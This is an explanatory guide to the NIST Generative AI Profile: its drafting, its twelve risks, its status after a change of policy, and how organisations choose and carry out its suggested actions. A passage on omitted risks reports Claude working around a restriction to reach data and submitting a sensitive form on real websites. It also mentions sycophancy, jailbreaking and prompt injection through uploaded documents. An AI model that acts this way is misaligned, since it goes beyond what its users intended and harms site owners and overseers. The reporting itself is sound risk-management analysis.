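# The NIST Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1)

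## What the Profile is, how it was written and whether it still applies

The NIST Generative AI Profile is voluntary US guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, meaning AI models that produce content such as text, images, audio or video. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, published it on 26 July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1. Its formal title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. The Profile describes twelve risks and suggests about two hundred actions for dealing with them. President Biden ordered the document and President Trump later revoked the order, but NIST has kept the Profile online and has not replaced it. However, NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework, on which the Profile is based, and has not said what will happen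 to the Profile afterwards.

### The framework underneath

The Profile makes little sense without the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Congress called for that framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. It is for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. In Part 1 NIST explains how to think about AI risk and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as safety, reliability, transparency and privacy. Part 2, the "Core", divides the work into four functions:

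- Govern covers the organisation as a whole: its policies, who answers for what, and how it oversees its AI systems.
- Map establishes what a system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure tests and tracks the risks that the mapping turned up.
- Manage decides which risks to treat first, and treats them.

Govern applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. NIST breaks the functions down into categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories, each of which states an outcome. Under Govern 1.3, for example, an organisation has a way to decide how much risk management a system needs, given the organisation's risk tolerance (the amount of risk it has decided to accept). The AI RMF itself does not specify how to achieve that outcome.

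NIST defines a profile as an implementation of the AI RMF's functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The US State Department, for example, has published one on AI and human rights. The Generative AI Profile is "cross-sectoral" because banks, hospitals and software firms may all use the same kind of model. They all get the same list, and each has to adapt it to its own case. The Profile is a companion to the AI RMF. NIST left some subcategories out of it and promised to add more in future revisions, so an organisation that works from the Profile alone will miss parts of the framework.

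NIST took the Profile's definition of generative AI from Biden's order. It narrowed that definition in a footnote, explaining that in practice the term generally refers to generative foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

The Profile is voluntary. NIST is a non-regulatory agency, as Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST official, pointed out in TechTarget's *U.S. concern about generative AI risks prompts NIST study* (2023). It does not inspect organisations against the Profile, approve their products or issue certificates, so a vendor cannot accurately call its product "NIST certified" based on the Profile. Some laws refer to the Profile, and any legal force it has comes from them.

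### How NIST wrote it

Work on the Profile began four months before the executive order that people usually credit for it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Generative AI Public Working Group on 22 June 2023, days after Biden met AI experts in San Francisco. According to NIST (2023), the group's first task was to gather input for a generative AI profile of the AI RMF. In the medium term it was to support NIST's work on testing, including an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference, and later to look at uses of generative AI in areas such as health and climate.

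NIST asked people to volunteer by 9 July 2023 and let them choose whether to help develop the profile, so being in the group does not by itself show that someone worked on the document. Tabassi told TechTarget that the biggest challenge was "doing it fast and doing it right". On doing it right, she said that the measurement science for showing that an AI system is safe, fair and trustworthy did not yet exist at NIST or anywhere else.

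On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. In section 4.1(a)(i)(A), he gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to develop a companion resource to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST published the final text on the last of those days, 26 July 2024. Its editorial board had approved the Profile only the day before. The White House emphasized that NIST had met the deadline, according to Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024).

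The order added a presidential instruction and a deadline to a project that was already under way. NIST planned to combine the working group's existing work with responses to a public request for information and publish the result as a draft.

By April 2024 the working group had more than 2,500 members, by the Department of Commerce's count. NIST ran it through an online workspace. The announcement of the group names no chair, and in the Profile's acknowledgements NIST thanks the group as a body. NIST also limited its focus to four considerations:

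- governance, meaning an organisation's own policies and oversight for generative AI;
- content provenance, meaning information on where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, for example from watermarks or signed metadata;
- pre-deployment testing, the checks that come before a system goes into use;
- incident disclosure, meaning how organisations record failures and tell others about them.

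This limit shaped the whole document. NIST acknowledges that the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations", though the twelve risks range much more widely, from weapons information to energy use. The actions on some risks may look thin because of the group's remit, so thin coverage doesn't mean that NIST thought a risk was small.

NIST credits eight people by name, all of them its own staff or guest researchers rather than the volunteers: Tabassi, Chloe Autio, Jesse Dunietz, Patrick Hall, Shomik Jain, Kamie Roberts, Reva Schwartz and Martin Stanley. NIST's publication page lists the same eight as authors, which is why some bibliographies list the Profile under Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024). A company that advertises its part in writing the Profile was most likely one of the 2,500 contributors who gave input, and NIST approved the text.

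### From draft to final text

NIST released the draft on 29 April 2024, two days after the order's 180-day mark, and took comments until 2 June. The Department of Commerce described the draft as a list of 13 risks and more than 400 actions. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024), released in July, lists 12 risks and "just over 200 actions" for the final version. These government figures support the often-repeated claim that NIST cut the actions by about half. NIST made the cut in the eight weeks after comments closed, and its release does not explain why.

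The reason for the drop from 13 risks to 12 is less clear. *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) describes ten risk categories in the draft, but two of the ten entries in its list each combine two headings, which makes twelve. The drop may reflect a difference in counting rather than NIST's removal of a risk.

NIST clearly changed some of the headings. "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" became "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", and "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" became "Harmful Bias or Homogenization". The final text covers hateful and stereotyping speech mainly under the first new heading. It also contains traces of the editing. One footnote still uses the old wording about recommendations, and NIST refers readers to tables in an Appendix B that, according to the table of contents, contains the references.

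Miller also reported that NIST had marked parts of the draft as "foundational", meaning the minimum set of actions for managing generative AI risk. A checklist that refers to foundational actions, thirteen risks or four hundred steps is probably based on the draft, and anyone using it should consult the final July 2024 text.

The Profile is meant for deployers (organisations that put a model or system to use without having built it) as well as developers. NIST addresses it to organisations in general and gives the use of large language models and the purchase of technology as examples of what a cross-sectoral profile can cover. The two announcements can mislead on this point because both describe the actions as steps that "developers" can take.

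Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Miller that the drafts were "really quite heroic" for an underfunded and understaffed agency with a six-month deadline. She also said that they were not meant to be comprehensive or to solve the problems, and that their value lay in providing a shared vocabulary and set of concepts. It seems fair to judge the final Profile by the same standard. NIST limited it to risks that had empirical evidence at the time of writing and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

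### Whether it still applies

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST had already carried out the order's instruction to write the Profile, and the revocation did not withdraw it. Following the Profile had always been voluntary, so the revocation didn't change anyone's obligations to follow it. The AI RMF was even more secure because its mandate came from an act of Congress.

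In January 2025, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) still described the Profile as "developed in part to fulfill" Biden's executive order. By mid-2026 NIST had removed those words but kept the rest of the entry, including the statement that the Profile can help organisations identify the risks of generative AI. NIST has not changed the Profile itself, which still cites the revoked order in its opening sentence and uses the order's definition of generative AI.

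A more serious uncertainty dates from 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. One of the plan's more than 90 recommended actions was for NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST states on its resource site for the framework that a revision is in progress, and in slides for a meeting on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised AI RMF as still to come. Judging by its public pages, NIST had issued neither a revised framework nor a revised Profile by early December 2026.

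The Action Plan names the AI RMF but not the Profile. Such an instruction would affect the Profile far more, because the Profile devotes whole risk categories to the subjects in question. Information Integrity covers misinformation and disinformation, and Environmental Impacts covers energy use and carbon emissions. Harmful Bias or Homogenization covers discrimination and models that work worse for some groups or languages, though whether that counts as a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion is debatable.

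NIST could leave the Profile as it is, edit those risks or withdraw the document, and its notices about the revision do not make clear which it will do. Its only commitment on record is from 2024, when it said under a different administration that future revisions would include additional subcategories, risks and actions. It did not mention changing or removing existing ones.

Every suggested action in the Profile also falls under a numbered subcategory of AI RMF 1.0. For example, GV-1.3-002 falls under Govern 1.3. If NIST renumbers or deletes subcategories in the new framework, the Profile's references will no longer match it. An organisation that relies on the Profile should cite it as the July 2024 text, tied to AI RMF 1.0, and keep its own copy.

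The line "Updated April 8, 2026" on the Profile's publication page almost certainly does not mean that the Profile was revised. The description, authors and citation on the page match those in a copy from December 2025. The PDF that NIST's server delivered on 23 June 2026 was still dated July 2024, and its opening sections were unchanged. The same update date appears on an unrelated page, NIST's announcement of the April 2024 drafts, *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*, so it probably reflects website maintenance.

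NIST released a concept note dated 7 April 2026 for a separate AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure. Much of its other recent work has also gone into separate documents. The March 2026 slides list draft guidelines on automated evaluations (NIST AI 800-2), a publication on monitoring systems after deployment (NIST AI 800-4) and forthcoming guidelines on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Profile remains NIST's general guidance on generative AI, but it doesn't contain NIST's current thinking on agents or evaluation.

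Finally, the official vocabulary has changed. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch (White House *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The next day NIST announced that it was updating its communications to match, and its pages began to refer to "SI". NIST's newer documents use "superintelligence" to mean what "AI" meant before, whereas researchers use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

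The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), and agencies have applied it unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some were still writing "AI" in December. NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence*, still uses the AI Risk Management Framework's old name.

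The main effect for users of the Profile is on searching. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems, which uses the term "SI systems" throughout and is numbered SP 2400-102. The 2023 edition was numbered NIST AI 100-2. A future edition of the Profile may likewise have a title without "AI" and a number other than 600-1.

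## Deciding which of the twelve risks apply to a system

Each organisation has to work out which of the Profile's twelve risks matter for its system. This depends on the model's design and training data, who has access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and what people use it for. The Profile lists the risks alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate importance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, counted seven of the twelve among the most significant and left out information security and harmful bias. That selection is the firm's own and would be a poor fit for some systems.

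### What each risk covers

The definitions in this table are shortened versions of NIST's. The questions are a practical way to apply them and do not come from the Profile.

| Risk | What it covers | Question to ask about the system |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and other dangerous materials | Can it answer advanced questions in chemistry or biology, or does it connect to design tools in those fields? |
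| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence and that may mislead users | Will anyone act on its factual statements? |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of and access to violent, threatening or radicalising content and advice on self-harm or crime, plus difficulty in limiting public exposure to hateful or stereotyping content | Can members of the public, including people in distress, type to it freely? |
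| Data privacy | Harm from the leakage, unauthorised use, disclosure or re-identification of personal or sensitive data | Do personal data enter the training set, the prompts or any connected files? |
| Environmental impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the heavy use of computing power in training and running models | Does the organisation train models, or run them on a large scale? |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Output that amplifies existing biases, is worse for some groups or languages, or is so uniform that it distorts decisions | Does the output affect how the organisation treats people? |
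| Human-AI configuration | Poor interactions between people and a system, such as over-reliance, needless avoidance, treating it as human or emotional entanglement | Do people turn to it for advice, decisions or company? |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction or that serves disinformation campaigns | Could its output reach a wide audience as news or evidence? |
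| Information security | Easier hacking, malware and phishing with AI's help, and new openings for attacks on the AI system itself | Can it write or run code, read outside content or reach other systems? |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets, and plagiarism | Could it reproduce its training data or reveal confidential business material? |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Easier production of and access to harmful imagery of this kind, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent | Can it generate or edit images or video? |
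| Value chain and component integration | Outside data, models or software that an organisation cannot trace or has not vetted properly | Did another organisation supply the model, the data or the plug-ins? |

One failure can belong to several of the twelve categories because NIST named some risks after their source, some after their outcome and some after the thing at risk.

Confabulation and information integrity are easy to confuse. Confabulation is an error by the model, such as a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy. Information integrity concerns the information that circulates in society, so a propagandist who uses a model to write a thousand fake news stories threatens it even if the model is working as its developer intended. Both risks apply when a model's false statements spread widely. NIST adds that confabulation is mostly a problem for text, since invention may be the point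 of an image or video.

Confabulation also differs from human-AI configuration. A doctor might accept a model's false summary of a patient's record without checking it. The false summary is a confabulation. The failure to check it is automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems, which falls under human-AI configuration. A more accurate model would produce fewer false summaries, but it might make the doctor less likely to check them.

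Data privacy is about people's information and information security is about attacks, so either risk can apply without the other. A model that correctly infers someone's illness from scattered facts harms that person's privacy without any break-in, while a thief who copies a model's weights breaches security, possibly without touching any personal data.

Offensive speech belongs under dangerous, violent or hateful content, but it can also be relevant to bias, since NIST says that the spread of stereotyping content can worsen the harms it lists there. Unfairly ranking one group of applicants is a case of harmful bias even if the recruitment tool never produces an offensive word. The obscene content category concerns imagery, much of it sexual.

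### Sorting the risks

The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The Profile gives no formula for combining the two, so each organisation has to set its own scale.

Suppose a hospital buys a language model to summarise patient records. Confabulation belongs at the top of the hospital's list of risks, because a model that writes by predicting the next words is likely to make some false statements, and one of them could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Obscene imagery can go near the bottom if the system produces only text. Hospital staff are unlikely to ask for weapons information, but the consequences could be so severe that the hospital would still need to know what tests the supplier has run.

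To decide whether the bias risk applies, an organization must also choose what to compare the system with. NIST points out that people can disagree about when a difference between groups amounts to harm, because harm means being made worse off than some baseline. It therefore uses examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been with no AI at all. The hospital could check whether summaries are less accurate for patients with notes in Spanish, and then whether those patients were better served before the hospital bought the system.

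NIST describes four dimensions along which risks vary. They are most useful for working out who can do something about a risk, and when:

- The lifecycle stage is the point at which a risk arises, from design through to decommissioning. The hospital cannot change how its supplier trained the model, but it controls how staff use it.
- Scope can be the model or system, a particular use, or the wider "ecosystem" beyond any one organisation. One ecosystem risk is "algorithmic monoculture", where many organisations depend on the same model and may all fail together.
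- The source may be the model's design, training or operation, its inputs or outputs, or human behaviour. NIST traces many of the risks to people, including people who repurpose a system unsafely without meaning any harm.
- On time scale, a risk may materialise abruptly or build up over years. A deepfake can hurt its victim at once, while disinformation wears away trust in public institutions slowly.

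A footnote in the Profile, the fifth, offers an optional way to group the risks. NIST derived it partly from the UK's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*:

- Technical or model risks: confabulation, dangerous or violent recommendations, data privacy, value chain and component integration, and harmful bias and homogenization.
- Misuse by humans: CBRN information or capabilities, data privacy, human-AI configuration, obscene content, information integrity and information security.
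- Ecosystem or societal risks: data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property.

NIST's three groups don't sort the risks well. Data privacy appears in all three. Human-AI configuration appears only under misuse, which NIST also calls "malicious use", but a nurse who trusts a summary too much is neither misusing the system nor acting maliciously. Dangerous content appears only under model risks, although NIST describes "jailbreaking", in which users deliberately craft prompts to get around a model's restrictions. NIST acknowledges that some risks cut across the groups.

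The boundary between misuse and security is also unclear. In slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, Sean McGregor distinguished accidents (which cause unintentional harm), misuse (which causes intentional harm) and security incidents (in which the AI system is the target). He noted that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails. If a hosted model fulfils a request it is not supposed to, that counts as a security incident. On this view, the same request could fall into different categories at two companies, depending on what each had forbidden.

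The groups work better as questions asked about every risk. Could the system cause this harm by failing? Could someone cause it on purpose? Could it build up across many organisations? For the hospital's privacy risk, the answer to all three is yes, and each calls for a different safeguard.

### Risks that NIST left out

NIST's rule of admitting only risks with empirical evidence behind them in mid-2024 kept the "speculative risks" of future systems off the list.

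There is a reasonable case for this rule. NIST argued that some risks are unknown and therefore hard to scope or evaluate, and that the science of measuring AI was generally immature. For example, an organisation can't test a system that nobody has built the way it can count false statements in a sample of summaries. The measurement problem persisted into 2026, when NIST wrote in the notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

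EPIC (2024), a US privacy advocacy group, asked NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of the general AI risks in the AI RMF. Like the evidence rule, this approach starts from harms that people already recognise, although EPIC was not defending that rule.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with smarter-than-human AI, wanted the list to include a separate category for misalignment risks. Its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), sent while the Profile was still a draft, describes these as risks that arise when a system's objectives, actions or behaviour depart from human values, intentions or expectations. MIRI argued that such risks need their own measurements and precautions, and that they can arise without any human interaction with the system.

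MIRI conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, but it expected the danger to grow with those capabilities. It responded to the charge of speculation by noting that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already monitoring for misalignment. It also cited sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, as a present-day example. MIRI's strongest point was its warning to NIST not to assume that a risk is small because it is difficult to measure. A rule that admits only risks with existing evidence encourages that mistake.

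NIST did not add the category. The draft had mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under human-AI configuration, as MIRI noted, but NIST removed those words from the final definition.

NIST also applied its rule unevenly. It begins its description of the CBRN risk with the words "In the future", cites research that found little effect from the models available at the time, and acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. The potential severity of that risk may well justify including it, but NIST could have made the same argument for misalignment.

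Since then, evidence has accumulated that AI systems sometimes act against instructions or outside their users' intentions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data, and in others it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The cases show that this behaviour occurs outside simulations, but they cannot show how common it is, because Anthropic selected and reported them itself.

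Government agencies now plan for such events. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which also announces a report on the results. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". *AI Incident Management*, by NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon (2026), linked the subject to the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for AI to become part of existing incident response practice. In October 2026 the National Security Agency, NIST's AI centre and other agencies issued guidance on "SI control incidents", which NSA (2026) defines as significant real-world actions by AI agents outside the user's intent.

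None of the twelve risks fits these events well. Information security covers people who attack with AI or attack an AI system, so it would cover an agent that exploits a software flaw only if the reader stretches the definition. Human-AI configuration is about how people respond to a system. Unintended actions now seem to meet NIST's own test of empirical evidence for inclusion in the list, and an organisation that uses agents should add them as a thirteenth risk. The Profile allows for this, since its suggested action GV-1.3-005 is to maintain an updated hierarchy of "identified and expected" risks. The hospital's summariser has little scope for unintended action if it only returns text to a doctor, while an agent that could change records or send messages would have much more.

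### Checking the 2024 evidence

The twelve definitions have held up better than the evidence behind them, and the CBRN description needs the most care. NIST wrote there that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning biological attacks, but it limited this finding to the models that existed at the time of the studies. One of those studies was a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which 12 teams spent 80 hours each, according to the research report *Bioweapons*.

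*Bioweapons* reports more worrying conclusions about 2025 models. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models were approaching the thresholds for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's o3 ranked in the 94th percentile among expert virologists, and Anthropic activated a stricter tier of protections, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because of biological concerns. These decisions were partly precautionary, and a high virology score doesn't show how much a model would help someone with no training.

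The main disagreement is over tacit knowledge, the practical skill scientists acquire over years of laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, treats the gap between describing a biological threat and producing one as large, especially for non-experts. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey dispute the importance of tacit knowledge as a barrier. They argue that safety assessments that rely on it, and on inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security.

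Researchers try to settle such questions with human uplift studies. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs these studies, says they measure AI's effect on human performance against a status quo. They are slow and demanding. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes an eight-week randomised trial by Hong and colleagues that enrolled 153 undergraduates with little laboratory experience and gave half of them access to leading models. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Developers may therefore have replaced the models by the time even a well-designed trial reports its results.

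NIST is still working out how to conduct these studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft of guidance, released on 24 November 2026 and open for comment until 22 February. A risk assessment should not present the "minimal assistance" finding as current. A deployer should ask its supplier for the latest test results on the exact model version it uses, and a developer of a highly capable model needs its own results.

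Information security has also changed quickly. In 2024 NIST cited reports that language models could find "some vulnerabilities" and write code to exploit them. By August 2026 it was seeking advice on adapting its National Vulnerability Database to AI-powered vulnerability research, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). NIST's draft report on attacks, released that November, concentrates on agents, so a security assessment that covers only a chatbot's prompts and replies is out of date.

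Some of the evidence was already old in 2024. NIST cites a "current" estimate that training one language model emits as much carbon as 300 return flights from San Francisco to New York, but the paper it links to is from 2019. An organisation that trains models should use its own energy figures, whatever the pending revision does to the material on bias, misinformation and the environment.

NIST identified a copyright risk where the use of protected works is not fair use, and warned that output reproducing memorised training data could infringe. It described the wider legal questions as still under debate. US courts have since decided some disputes over training data, with differing results, so an organisation needs current legal advice on its own training data and outputs.

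## Choosing the suggested actions and carrying them out

Once an organisation knows which risks matter for its system, it can choose from the suggested actions, which fill 34 pages of tables in the Profile. Few organisations will need all of them. NIST says that some actions for developers may not be relevant to deployers, and leaves each organisation to decide which apply. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter of the underlying framework that lists the subcategories, likewise states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist".

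### How to read the tables

Each table covers one subcategory of the AI RMF, and its heading gives the outcome the organisation is trying to reach. Each row has an action ID, the action and tags for the risks it addresses. The last line lists the roles the subcategory concerns.

In the action ID MS-2.5-003, "MS" stands for Measure (the other functions are GV, MP and MG), "2.5" is the subcategory and "003" means the third action under it. Measure 2.5 calls for evidence that the system is valid and reliable. The action is to check the sources and citations in the system's output, both before release and during use, and the only risk it is tagged with is confabulation. The roles listed at the foot of the table are domain experts and "TEVV", NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, validation and verification.

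The roles apply to the subcategory as a whole, and NIST warns that some will not fit every action in it. Because the roles are tasks, such as procurement or AI design, they don't show whether an action is for developers or deployers. For example, Govern 3.2 lists only AI design, but one of its actions is to set policies for user feedback, which many deployers need. The roles are useful for working out which colleagues to consult.

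A count of the final text gives these totals:

| Function | Suggested actions | Subcategories with actions | Subcategories without actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 15 of 19 | 2.2, 2.3, 3.1, 5.2 |
| Map | 39 | 9 of 18 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5, 4.2 |
| Measure | 72 | 16 of 22 | 1.2, 2.1, 2.4, 3.1, 4.1, 4.3 |
| Manage | 43 | 9 of 13 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.1 |
| Total | 212 | 49 of 72 | 23 |

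The suggested actions cover the risks very unevenly. NIST tagged 73 actions with information integrity, 31 with CBRN, 18 with confabulation and 4 with environmental impacts. One action can have as many as seven tags, so the counts for all twelve risks add up to more than the 212 actions. The count for information integrity is high mainly because the working group focused on content provenance, and NIST usually gave provenance actions that tag.

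The number of actions therefore does not measure a risk's importance. A company with a text-only customer service chatbot has little use for the many actions on watermarks and metadata, but it badly needs the few on false answers. The actions also vary greatly in how much work they require. A lawyer might draft the terms of use required by GV-4.2-001 in a day, while MS-2.11-002 involves assessing fairness across demographic groups, with methods that include field tests, red-teaming and manually labelling a sample of real traffic. The percentage of actions completed is thus a very poor measure of how well an organisation manages its risks.

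### An order for choosing

NIST doesn't prescribe a way to select actions. The following order avoids most of the wasted work:

1. **Decide who is the developer and who is the deployer.** An organisation can be both, for instance if it builds its own product on another company's model. It should settle this for each part of the system, because it can only act on the parts it controls and has to ask suppliers about the rest.
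2. **Filter by risk.** The tags are good enough for a first pass through the tables, but the organisation should then read the rows under any subcategory that concerns its main risks, whatever their tags.
3. **Set a risk tolerance.** It should be specific enough for a test to show whether the system is within it. An organisation that waits until it has seen the test results will be tempted to choose a limit that the system already meets.
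4. **Pick the actions.** Many Govern actions produce only a policy. For each serious risk, it makes sense to pair one with a Measure action that tests whether the policy works and a Manage action for when it doesn't. If an action looks relevant but the organisation decides against it, a sentence on the reason will save argument later.
5. **Name an owner and a record for each action.** The owner should be a person or team with the authority to do the work. The record should include the date, the version of the model, the result and any decision that followed. (Whether such a record would satisfy a court or an auditor is a separate question.)
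6. **Return to the AI RMF** for the subcategories that NIST left out of the Profile.

### What the tags miss

Doing the second step only by filtering a spreadsheet of the actions by tag will miss some of the most important actions, although it looks like the quickest way.

The clearest case is Measure 2.10, the subcategory on privacy risk. NIST tagged none of its three actions with data privacy. One of them, MS-2.10-001, is to red-team the system to see whether it reveals training data or personal and confidential information. NIST tagged that action with human-AI configuration, information integrity and intellectual property.

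The tags leave a similar gap for confabulation. MP-2.3-001 involves comparing a system's output with known facts, and MP-2.3-003 involves using fact-checking techniques, but both are tagged only for information integrity. MG-2.4-004, which covers setting criteria for deactivating a system, is tagged only for information security, although an organisation might need to deactivate a system because of false answers, discrimination or almost any other risk on the list.

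Inconsistent wording causes further trouble for anyone who searches the text:

- Two actions have the tag "CBRN Information and Capability" instead of "CBRN Information or Capabilities", so a search for the usual wording finds 29 of the 31. One of the two it misses, GV-1.3-007, is to plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk.
- The tags use "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", while the list of risks has "or".
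- GV-1.4-002, on acceptable use policies, has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks.
- The ID of the first action under Govern 4.3 appears as "GV4.3--001", so a search for the correct form fails.

Searching for a single word such as "CBRN" or "bias" avoids most of the wording problems, but it doesn't help with missing tags, which can only be found by reading the tables. An organisation that reads the tables once can correct the tags in its own copy.

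### What to take from the AI RMF

NIST encourages organisations to use the AI RMF and its Playbook, an online collection of further suggestions, alongside the Profile. Three of the 23 omissions matter for almost any system.

Map 1.5 covers determining and documenting the organisation's risk tolerance. The Profile repeatedly refers to risk tolerance and includes an action to re-evaluate it (GV-1.3-006), but none to set it. An organisation that starts from the Profile could easily write a test plan with nothing to compare the results against.

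Under Manage 1.1, organizations decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The Profile partly covers this in GV-1.3-002, on minimum thresholds for "go/no-go" decisions, but a system can meet every safety threshold and still not be useful. Under Manage 2.1, which the Profile also omits, organizations consider whether an alternative without AI would do the job.

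Measure 2.4 is about monitoring how the system and its components behave in production. Again the Profile has related actions elsewhere, mostly under Manage 4.1, but they are a patchy guide to what an organisation should monitor. Newer work from NIST helps here. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories:

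- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service;
- human factors, including whether it is transparent to the people who use it;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with regulations and directives;
- large-scale impacts on people.

These categories are useful headings for a monitoring plan, but they are not a tested method. Rao and colleagues say that best practices and validated methods in this area are still at an early stage.

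Some of the other omitted subcategories concern people. Govern 2.2 covers training in risk management, Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and Map 3.5 covers human oversight. Manage 1.4 covers documenting the risks that remain, after treatment, for end users and organisations that acquire the system.

The Playbook is also useful for subcategories that are in the Profile. For Manage 1.3, which covers responses to high-priority risks, NIST suggests drawing on the results of Govern 1, Map 5 and Measure 2. In other words, an organisation should base its response on what it has already found out about the system.

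### An invented example: an insurer's chatbot

Suppose an insurer uses a vendor's language model to build a chatbot for its home insurance customers. The chatbot searches the insurer's policy documents to answer questions about cover. It can also look up a customer's own claims and read documents the customer uploads.

The insurer deploys the vendor's model and develops the chatbot, so it controls the documents, the connection to customer records, and the decision to release the chatbot. It decides that its main risks are confabulation, data privacy, information security, and value chain and component integration.

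The table shows seven of the actions it might choose. The actions come from the Profile, while the details, owners and records are invented.

| Action | What the insurer does | Owner | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-6.1-009: vendor due diligence | Examines the vendor's handling of privacy, security and intellectual property, and searches incident and vulnerability databases for its products | Procurement | Vendor assessment for a named model version |
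| GV-1.3-002: minimum thresholds for approval | Sets limits that the chatbot must meet before release, including at most 2% false answers | Risk committee | Signed limits, dated before testing |
| MS-2.5-003: review of sources and citations | Checks that each policy clause the chatbot cites exists and supports the answer | Claims specialists | Marked test answers |
| MS-2.7-007: security red-teaming | Tries attacks such as hiding instructions in an uploaded document | Security team | Attacks, results and fixes |
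| MS-2.10-001: privacy red-teaming | Tries to make the chatbot reveal personal data, such as another customer's claims | Privacy officer | Attempts, results and fixes |
| MG-2.4-004: criteria for deactivation | Decides what would make it switch the chatbot off, such as one confirmed leak of a customer's records | Head of customer service | Criteria and the name of the person on call |
| MG-4.1-002: monitoring after release | Reviews a sample of real conversations every week, and checks that the reviewers are catching errors | Operations team | Weekly error counts and follow-up |

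If the insurer had filtered the tables by its four main risks, it would have found six of these seven actions. It would have missed MS-2.10-001, the privacy test, even though data privacy was one of those risks.

The 2% limit shows how much the Profile leaves to the user. Suppose the claims specialists mark 400 test answers and find 4 false ones. The error rate in the test is 1%, but 400 answers are only a sample, and the chatbot's true error rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that is reasonably plausible given this result, is about 2.3%. A chatbot with a true error rate of exactly 2% would have roughly a one in ten chance of making four or fewer errors in a test of this size. The test therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot meets the limit.

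If the specialists instead find 8 false answers in 800, the error rate is still 1%, but the upper bound falls to about 1.8%. That result does show, at the 95% level, that the chatbot meets the limit. Even with no errors, a test would need at least 149 answers to show this.

The Profile doesn't specify the 2% or the 800, so the insurer has to choose both, and should do so before the test begins. If it kept adding questions until the chatbot passed, it would be more likely to approve a chatbot that was over the limit.

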